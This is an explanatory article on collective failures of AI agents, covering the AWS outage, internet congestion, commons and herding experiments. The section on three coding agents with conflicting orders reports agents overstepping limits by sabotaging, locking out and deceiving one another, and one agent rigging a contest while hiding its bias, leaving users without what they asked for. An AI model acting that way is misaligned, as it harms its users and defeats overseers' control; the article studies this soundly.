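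At AWS, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines running the lease software, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, but this released a backlog of delayed network updates, and a second system fell behind. New virtual servers started without working network connections. An automatic health checker found some of them faulty, removed them from service, and returned them when the next check succeeded. These repeated removals and returns overloaded the checker, which triggered another safeguard that took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched off that safeguard at 9:36, and AWS did not fully recover until the afternoon.

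Bronson, Charapko and colleagues set out the idea of metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), drawing on a decade of experience with very large computer systems. According to the abstract, quoted in Tanglao (2022), the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. The AWS outage fits this well, because the spare Enactors, the repeated lease attempts and the health checker were all there to keep the service running.

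Metastable failures are fairly common. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 of them in public incident reports from organizations of many sizes. Brooker (2021) praised the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

Engineers can look for these failures in advance. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Amazon's research site, showed how to build models that predict when a service is vulnerable. Yet AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the lease collapse. It has since said it will add tests of that recovery process.

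### Three coding agents with conflicting orders

Unlike a pricing program, an AI agent might be able to recognize that it is in a feedback loop. The experiment in which Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders offers some evidence on whether agents recognize these loops and what happens next.

The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines. Each was told to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, but in a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

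Whenever one agent installed its version, it undid another's work, and the second agent then undid the first's by restoring its own. Agents that did not know their orders conflicted had some reason to see this as deliberate interference, and with every model tested, they soon did. They moved from protecting their own work to sabotage, locking one another out, shutting down one another's programs and disguising what they were doing. Some automated their attacks, so the fight could continue without further decisions by any agent.

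At least one agent considered the harm it might do. A copy of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's more capable models, noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. The comparison was defensible given what the agent knew, but all three agents could make it and each decide to cut off the others.

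Agents can undo one another's work even when their orders don't conflict and none of them is hostile. In a separate Anthropic project, agents working together to compile the core of the Linux operating system all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote one another's changes.

In the experiment with conflicting orders, Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-checking software, reports that force settled 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6. Most runs with the newer Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

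In many of the truces, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But some runs with the Mythos models counted as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before relenting. Hyrax claims that these models typically attacked first and cleaned up afterward. Anthropic says that they "often" locked others out before making peace, but gives no count.

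Several Mythos 5 groups agreed to settle the matter with a contest, in which they would write a version in each language and keep the fastest. In one group, the agent assigned to Rust proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a favorable test. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their orders. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users would not have received what they asked for, and that none of them had agreed to a contest.

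### Whether more capable agents stop sooner

One seller ended the price spiral by changing its own price, because the other seller's program followed automatically. At AWS, engineers had to both repair the original fault and cut the flow of work that kept the queues full. In both cases people had to notice the problem and intervene. The coding agents could stop on their own, but a truce required all three to agree.

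In Anthropic's experiment, the more capable models stopped sooner, but every model began by sabotaging the others. Greater ability therefore seems to have shortened the sabotage without preventing it. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly. The newer models were also trained differently from the older ones, so the improvement may not come from ability.

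The 98% figure is not a forecast, either, because all the agents were Claude models, and the researchers arranged the conflict and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that conflicting orders and such broad powers rarely occur together in normal use, though Anthropic says behavior in a real deployment inspired the experiment. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Mythos 5.2 (Franzen, 2026).

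Future training could reduce these problems or make them worse. Anderson worries that more aggressive training will make agents overeager, so that small misunderstandings turn into conflicts even when the agents are supposed to cooperate. Training them to resist manipulation by other agents might help, but it could also make them cling to their current goal and resist correction.

These questions will matter more if companies let AI agents handle outages. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many routine problems and eventually meet one that they make worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done about it, perhaps while the agents were still intervening. AWS's engineers already faced a simpler version of this when a safeguard kept removing working machines, and they switched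 the safeguard off.

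## Congestion: the internet collapse of 1986 and the price of anarchy

The early internet had the same kind of retry problem that kept AWS down. In October 1986, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. More of these "congestion collapses" followed. Van Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, investigated with his colleague Mike Karels. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) explained what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

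### How resending jammed the network

Computers split data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If no acknowledgment comes back before a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. But on a busy network the packet may only be waiting in a queue, and the duplicate makes the queue longer.

Senders using the standard timer waited twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. But round trips become longer and less predictable as a network fills up. If ρ is the share of capacity in use, the average round-trip time and its variation both grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), so they are twice as large at 50% load as on an empty network, and ten times as large at 90%. During one collapse the network was running at 75% of capacity, where Jacobson expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen. He calculated that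 the standard timer could cope with loads of 30% at most. Above that, senders began to resend packets that were still on their way.

In his model of the queue, the loop gain is the fraction of one interval's load that remains in the next or returns as duplicates. Once the gain exceeds 1, the queue grows exponentially until the senders slow down.

New connections made matters worse by sending a batch of packets at once. A computer on a fast local network could deliver eight packets to the first gateway at 200 times the speed of the line beyond it. In one test, a connection that started this way used only 35% of the available capacity and wasted the rest on resending data, some of which it sent five times.

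### Jacobson's repair

Jacobson started from the principle that a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one leaves. Each sender has a window, which is the maximum number of unacknowledged packets it can have in transit.

A sender starts with a window of one packet and adds one packet for each acknowledgment, so the window doubles every round trip and reaches 32 packets after five. Jacobson called this "slow start", though it is slow only compared with sending everything at once.

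When a timer runs out, the sender treats it as a sign of congestion, because packets are rarely damaged in transit. It records half of its current window as a safe level and starts again from one packet. The window grows quickly up to the safe level, and then by only about one packet per round trip. The sender cuts its window sharply and grows it cautiously because a network fills much faster than it drains. Halving is a reasonable guess in two common situations. If the sender is just starting, half of its current window got through a moment ago, and if it is established, it has probably just lost half of its capacity to a new sender.

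Under exponential backoff, the sender waits longer each time the same packet fails, for example one second, then two, four and eight. Jacobson defended this with an analogy to other unstable systems, not a proof. In theory even exponential backoff can fail with an unlimited number of users, but he considered it good enough in practice. He also replaced the timer with one that measures how much round-trip times vary and waits longer when they vary more.

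He tested the changes on four large transfers that shared one link and started three seconds apart. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, one transfer got less than a tenth as much capacity as the others, and about a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link, though two of them ran almost twice as fast as the other two.

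The repair depends on senders limiting themselves, because a sender that ignores the rules can take the capacity that others give up. Jacobson recognized that senders alone could not guarantee fair shares and proposed that gateways drop most of the packets from any machine that took too much. Sharing capacity is harder when senders benefit from ignoring the rules, but this was a secondary problem in 1986 because the old software hurt its own users as well as everyone else.

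### The price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists measure the damage from selfish choices with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means selfish choices don't raise the total cost above that minimum.

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Suppose two roads connect a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. It is never slower than the wide road, so every driver takes it, and everyone's trip takes an hour. If a planner could decide what fraction used the narrow road, the average trip would take

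x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x² hours.

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. The planner's split would save half of the drivers 30 minutes without delaying the others. But it would not last, because each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in any road network that meets three conditions. The travel time on each road must be a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic. There must be so many drivers that each one has a negligible effect on traffic, and they must have settled into a pattern in which no driver can shorten their trip by switching routes.

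The 4/3 bound depends most on the assumption about travel times. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours, the ratio would be about 2.15, and higher powers would raise it without limit. Delays on the internet also climb steeply near capacity, as Jacobson's 1/(1 − ρ) shows, so the bound doesn't apply to a network that is nearly full.

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everyone down. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) uses a version of this problem with six packets and two routes. Each route has its own narrow junction and wide junction. The narrow one comes first on the first route and second on the second route. A narrow junction delays each packet by 10 times the number of packets using it, and a wide junction delays each packet by 50 plus that number. With three packets on each route, each packet's total delay is 30 +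 53 = 83.

Suppose an engineer adds a shortcut from the first route's narrow junction to the second's, with a delay of 10 plus the number of packets using it. A packet on the first route can switch to the shortcut and have a total delay of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. This raises the delay on the second route to 93, so a packet there switches too, for a delay of 92. The traffic settles with two packets on each of the three routes, and every packet has a delay of 92. None gains by going back, since its delay would then be 93. The price of anarchy is 92/83, or about 1.11. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) points to examples of the paradox in internet routing, power grids and city traffic.

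Language models can learn to spread out across roads, but this does not remove the price of anarchy. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) simulated 40 commuters choosing between two roads for 20 days. On the first day, all 40 took the road that was faster when empty. Some then switched, and the traffic settled once both roads took equally long. This was clearly better than the first day, but selfish drivers also end up with equal travel times, as in Pigou's example, where both roads take an hour when everyone is on the narrow one.

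### Overusing a commons

A road recovers once the traffic leaves, but a fishery can take years to recover because the fish that people catch cannot breed. A fishery is a commons, a limited resource that many people share and cannot easily keep others from using. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the danger of overusing a commons famous in 1968, calling it "the tragedy of the commons".

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that this outcome is avoidable. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without privatizing them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. In successful communities, users typically monitored one another, punished first offenses lightly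 and repeated ones more heavily, and helped make the rules.

The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, whose programs asked for a place 30 times a second, had no such arrangements. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the system accepted only about one in 20,500. Frequent requests help a single agent, because it is more likely to be first when a place opens. When every agent makes them, none gains an advantage, and the system still receives all the extra requests.

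Exponential backoff, in which a program doubles its wait after each refusal, would have greatly reduced the traffic. A program that asks 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests in an hour, while one that starts at the same rate and backs off sends about 17. But an agent that backed off alone would probably have lost its place to the others, so the agents would have needed to agree on the rule or have the system enforce it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could settle on such protocols, and notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Readers cannot calculate the price of anarchy here because Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted.

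GovSim (2024) tested language models on a commons by simulating a group of agents that share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that the rest failed mostly because they could not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

More recent models still make this mistake. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. If S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r its growth rate, the reserve regrows each round by

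r × S × (1 − S/K).

Regrowth peaks at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. In the scarcest setting, the peak was 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round, while the agents needed 11 from the reserve. At full capacity, they could have closed the gap by each using about half a kilowatt-hour less, out of a nightly demand of 10.

When regrowth could cover demand, all three models tested kept the reserve healthy. In the scarcest setting, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. Over 90% of the resulting shortage, which the agents had to cover from the ordinary grid, came in the second half of the run. Emptying the reserve worked against the agents' own instructions, which were to keep their own supply going for the whole run.

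Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would drain it, much as the models did. The models may have discounted future service this heavily, or they may instead have misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and two of the three were small, cheap versions.

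In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote and voted on rules for a GovSim fishery. Making their own rules increased how often the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to support all five.

Large groups may need such rules more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, three models wrote selfish and public-spirited strategies for a commons game, and simulated users copied the setups that earned the most. Groups of 4 ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, while groups of 64 got only 15% of the way. In a small group, public-spirited agents are more likely to find themselves with others like them, and they then benefit from one another's restraint.

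### Whether smarter agents share better

Intelligence should help when a group fails because its members don't foresee the consequences, which was the main problem in GovSim, but even then the evidence is mixed. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had the models reason for longer in the scarcest setting, the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10% with Gemini but did not improve with GPT or Grok.

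A smarter agent may also be better at spotting chances to free-ride on others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 study in which reasoning models free-rode more often than other models and avoided paying to punish free-riders. Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025) describe a simulated queue for computing time in which agents formed coalitions to monopolize the cheap hours in four of six trials.

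Predicting what others will do can backfire too. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested different instructions for reasoning about GovSim on five copies of one model. The resource lasted for 27% of the game without special instructions, and for an average of 16%, 32% and 47% with three methods that relied on predicting the other agents. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its share first. When the instructions told agents to work out from the situation how to divide the work, the resource lasted for 85% of the game.

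Intelligence helps least when agents must choose different options and have nothing to tell them apart. In another of the team's tests, two agents had to collect eight targets and got nothing if they picked the same one. If both agents choose from the same probabilities, their chance of colliding is the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is at least 1/8. If they avoid a collision, six targets remain and the minimum is 1/6, then 1/4, then 1/2. Their chance of finishing without a collision is therefore at most

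7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

However intelligent the agents are, they cannot exceed this limit while both choose from the same probabilities. Copies of one model can do far worse because they tend to favor the same target and, after colliding, switch to the same alternative.

Giving the agents different labels solves most of the problem. Yuan and colleagues switched off the randomness in the model's answers, told the agents to work out a division of the targets, and gave them ten steps. Pairs with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Naming one agent A0 and the other A1 raised this to 92.7%, and naming them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. But the labels work only if the agents use them, and in a similar test without the instruction to work out a division, pairs named Leader and Follower never succeeded.

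An agent's attitude can matter as much as its ability. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* also reports tests in which three agents shared a resource that could serve only one of them. Agents whose instructions described them as cautious overloaded it 25% of the time, about as often as if each had requested it at random with a probability of one third. That rose to 89% when the instructions described them as optimistic. Caution has drawbacks too, and across all the experiments some agents went 100 rounds without being served.

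Neil Johnson, who studied the sub-second market crashes, argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) that whether more sophisticated agents do better depends on how scarce the resource is. He had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Agents that chose independently at random overloaded it least when it could serve fewer than about half of them. Above that point, agents that differed from one another and learned from experience did better and rarely overloaded it. The comparison favors the random agents, because Johnson set their chance of requesting the resource to exactly the share of agents it could serve. The learning agents were tiny models of the GPT-2 generation, and Johnson's software imposed their rules for learning, so the halfway point may not hold for today's agents.

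## Herding: the Music Lab experiment repeated with AI agents

Drivers who all pick the same road slow one another down. Copying can do harm even without congestion, because people who copy don't reveal their own information to those who come after them. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, both published in 1992, explain how this happens in information cascades, where each person does best to ignore their own information and follow the people ahead of them.

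### How sensible people settle on the wrong answer

Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as a short trial, that is right two times in three. They can see earlier people's choices but not the signals behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar case.

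Say the product is good. Ann goes first and follows her signal, so she adopts with probability 2/3. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. The possible outcomes are:

both adopt: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

both reject: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

they differ: 1 − 5/9 − 2/9 = 2/9.

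Suppose Carol, who goes third, sees that Ann and Bob both adopted. The probability of this is 5/9 if the product is good and 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds are 5 to 2 that it is good. A bad signal of her own would halve those odds to 5 to 4, which still favors adopting. Carol therefore adopts whatever her signal, and Dan can't infer her signal from her choice. He starts with the same 5 to 2 odds and also adopts whatever his signal. The same is true of everyone after him, so adoptions after the first two add no evidence about whether the product is good.

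If Ann and Bob differ, their signals cancel and Carol starts afresh, as if she were first. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong choice is

(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%. It rarely takes long. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 1 in 1,800.

The crowd is therefore right 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% for one person alone. If 101 people voted on their own signals without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The crowd does worse because its members' choices reveal almost none of the information in their signals.

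The crowd would do better, and be right 80% of the time, if people with balanced evidence followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin. A slightly better-informed leader can make the crowd less accurate. If Ann's signal is a bit more reliable than everyone else's, Bob copies her regardless of his own, and the whole crowd is only as accurate as Ann. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges on the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this danger.

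Information cascades are also fragile. Suppose a million people have adopted a product, and then a public report, no more reliable than one person's signal, suggests that it is bad. The odds that the product is good fall to 5 to 4, and the next person with a bad signal rejects it.

Language models seem to lean on others most when evidence is weak. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports a test in which nine models combined a private clue with the opinions of up to three advisers. An ideal reasoner would give each source a weight of 1. When the clues and advisers were right 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight of more than 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. With more reliable evidence, they gave every source too little weight. Relying on others is risky when evidence is weak, because in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model a crowd whose signals are right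 55% of the time ends up wrong about 43% of the time. But the test used a legal problem for the weak evidence and medical and investment problems for the stronger evidence, so the subject may explain part of the difference.

### The original Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied herding without signals of known accuracy, which people rarely have when making real choices. They built an online music market, now known as the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to and download unfamiliar songs.

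The researchers ran two experiments with the same 48 songs, each time dividing people among nine separate "worlds". People in one world saw no information about others' choices, so its downloads measured each song's own appeal. People in the other eight saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The first experiment arranged the songs in a random grid, and the second ranked them by downloads.

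Seeing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the songs were ranked. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the researchers inverted the popularity figures shown to some of 12,207 new participants. The false popularity became real for most songs, though the most appealing ones eventually regained their popularity.

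### 168,480 agents choose songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI agents. It tested 13 models, including five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The 48 songs were newly made with a music generator, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The agents saw only the songs' titles and lyrics.

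Each model had 17 worlds. The independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts. Eight "weak-influence" worlds of 720 agents each showed how many times each song had already been recommended, with the titles in random order. Eight "strong-influence" worlds, also of 720 agents each, listed the most recommended songs first. The total was 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

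Every agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. In the influence worlds, each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. The counts could affect both which lyrics an agent chose to read and whether it then recommended the songs.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far popularity strayed from independent taste with a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a song's share of recommendations is q in the independent world and p in an influence world, the divergence is the sum of

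p × log(p/q)

over all the songs. It is zero when the shares match, and a song that rises from 2% to 20% adds 0.2 × log 10. All 13 models diverged significantly under both kinds of influence. On average they diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. The models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

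The same songs also fared very differently from world to world. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. Between random halves of the independent worlds, the difference was only 0.3 points. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence three of the five were slightly more predictable than people.

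The results depended heavily on which agents went first. Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's final popularity with its appeal in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
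|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Copying accounts for only part of the high figures for the first 30 agents. Agents running the same model have similar tastes, so early agents would predict later ones to some extent even if no agent saw any counts. But taste cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B. Under strong influence, its first 30 agents predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.998, while the correlation for appeal was only 0.118.

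The models differed most from people in whether they recovered, meaning that their later choices moved closer to independent taste. Hashemi and colleagues tested this by comparing the first and second halves of the recommendations in each influence world. Human choices moved closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices moved in either direction, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. This is weaker evidence against the better models, because their choices had hardly strayed from independent taste and had little room to move closer. The models might also have recovered in a longer run.

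Models with higher scores on a general index of ability diverged less, with a correlation across the 13 models of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so the data cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. The 13 did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The Music Lab's first experiment also showed songs in a grid, while the agents always saw a list. People favored songs near the top even when the order was random, but most models did not. Some of what looks like human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a habit of starting at the top. If so, the true gap between people and models is wider than the measured one.

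A more basic limit is that the task had no right answer, and agents gained nothing by judging well. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles also had little information besides the counts. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell by more than a third. Each population also ran on a single model, and the agents could not talk to one another, unlike those in the real swarms described in a later section.

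### The case that herding comes from the prompt

Some apparent herding may result from how researchers set up their experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against the six requirements its name stands for: varied profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and realism, which means checking claims about people against data from people. About 91% of the simulations broke at least one requirement. Given the instructions from these simulations, six leading models correctly identified the experiment's purpose 65.2% of the time.

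The auditors also reran five experiments, including one on herding by Cho and colleagues. In the original, an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had picked each option. The auditors replaced these numbers with a round-table discussion, in which the agent had to work out what the others thought. This reduced herding, and in some versions eliminated it. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original as in the discussion version. For example, if 40% of agents changed their answers after a discussion, about 51% would have done so after reading the numbers.

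This shows that the form of social information matters, but it doesn't refute the original effect. A discussion gives agents reasons as well as numbers, so the new version changed both what they knew and how they learned it.

The Music Lab experiment with AI agents addresses part of the criticism. Its counts came from other agents' choices, and each choice changed what the next agent saw. The agents had varied personas and were not told to follow the crowd, and Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with human data. But the agents had no memory, never spoke to one another, and still saw only counts of others' choices. Using new songs also makes the famous experiment little harder to recognize, and if a model recognized it, the model might reproduce the behavior expected of participants.

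These weaknesses matter more for conclusions about people than for the safety of AI agents that rank products or review papers. Such agents could easily see similar tallies in their ordinary work, and copying them would be harmful whether or not the agents had read about the Music Lab.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Letting agents talk does not solve the problem, because they may not mention the facts the group needs. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. For example, four agents might have to choose between A and B. All four know the same three facts in favor of A, and each also knows a different fact in favor of B. A looks better to each agent, although together they have four facts for B and only three for A. As *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains, a single agent with all the facts can solve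 the task, so a group's failure must come from how its members interact.

Human groups often fail these tasks. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. In Anthropic's version, described in the first section, groups of four discussed choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have reached a majority for the right option 31% of the time. Only groups running the best model did much better, and some did worse.

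Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting would not fix this. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter is easier for a liar to mislead, and a more suspicious agent is more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. Human institutions deal with this tradeoff by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

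### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also reach agreement without any discussion or tally. In the naming game from the first section, paired agents try to pick the same name. Ashery and colleagues found that, with three of the four models, populations choosing from ten names settled on a single one by about the 15th round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement about as quickly.

Once a population had settled on a name, the researchers added agents that always used a different one. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. With one model, populations that started on the weaker name abandoned it even without these agents.

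Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models were repeating what they had read about such games. They described the game to 14 models, most of which recognized it as a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Ashery's team replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models they questioned believed they had only one partner. If players had just repeated their first successful choice, different pairs would have stuck on different names. Small minorities also overturned some established names, which models repeating what they had read would have kept.

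The reply is convincing about the minorities and the populations' preference for certain names. It is less convincing about agreement itself, since knowing that matching is rewarded probably helps agents to match.

### Populations stuck on an opinion their members do not favor

Agents in the naming game had a reason to match each other. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that reason and still found strong conformity. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions. At each step, they showed one agent a list of everyone else's opinions and asked it to choose which of the two to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous opinion. The team tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

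One formula fitted almost all the results. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent supports the first is

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias toward the first opinion. If there is no bias and the population is almost evenly split, β is the loop gain, because a small lean of m produces an expected lean of about βm in the next choice. Small leans therefore grow if β is above 1.

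When β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent facing an even split supports the first opinion 69% of the time. But if 95% of the others hold the second opinion, the agent supports the first only 6% of the time. The population can remain stuck with about 94% of agents holding the second opinion, even though they lean toward the first. If h rises above about 0.27, the population returns to the first opinion.

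For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a trap can exist. The share was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a GPT-5 model. An attacker could exploit such a trap. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always took one side of a question about gender identity, the other 50 switched to that side and stayed there after the 35 had left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

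De Marzo and colleagues call these trapped populations misaligned, a term that sometimes overstates the problem, since the 100 pairs included pizza versus pasta. The PIMMUR objection is also stronger here than for the Music Lab experiment, because the agents saw only a list of names and opinions and so had little besides their own bias to weigh against the majority.

The two experiments also gave conflicting results on whether better models herd less. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less susceptible, while De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed the majority more closely. This may be because De Marzo's team switched reasoning off or set it to a minimum in models that offered it, while reasoning models resisted best in the Music Lab experiment. The tasks also differed, since agents judging songs at least had lyrics to read. Repeating the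 opinion experiment with reasoning switched on would help show which difference matters.

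## When many agents run on the same model

Copies of one model can fail together without seeing one another's choices, unlike people in an information cascade. Agents make correlated errors when they err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. These errors are a particular danger in a monoculture, a population whose members depend on the same model or very similar ones.

Anthropic has seen several mostly harmless examples of agents making the same choices. In one case, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When agents wrote short stories on subjects of their choice, several of them, in several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile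 itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar problems. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do well by cooperating but are tempted to betray one another, agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once, which lowered their scores.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

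### A market of language-model traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated how such similarity could affect a market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Traders buy and sell one asset for 100 rounds. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. Some of the traders are language models, which see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The others are noise traders, which buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

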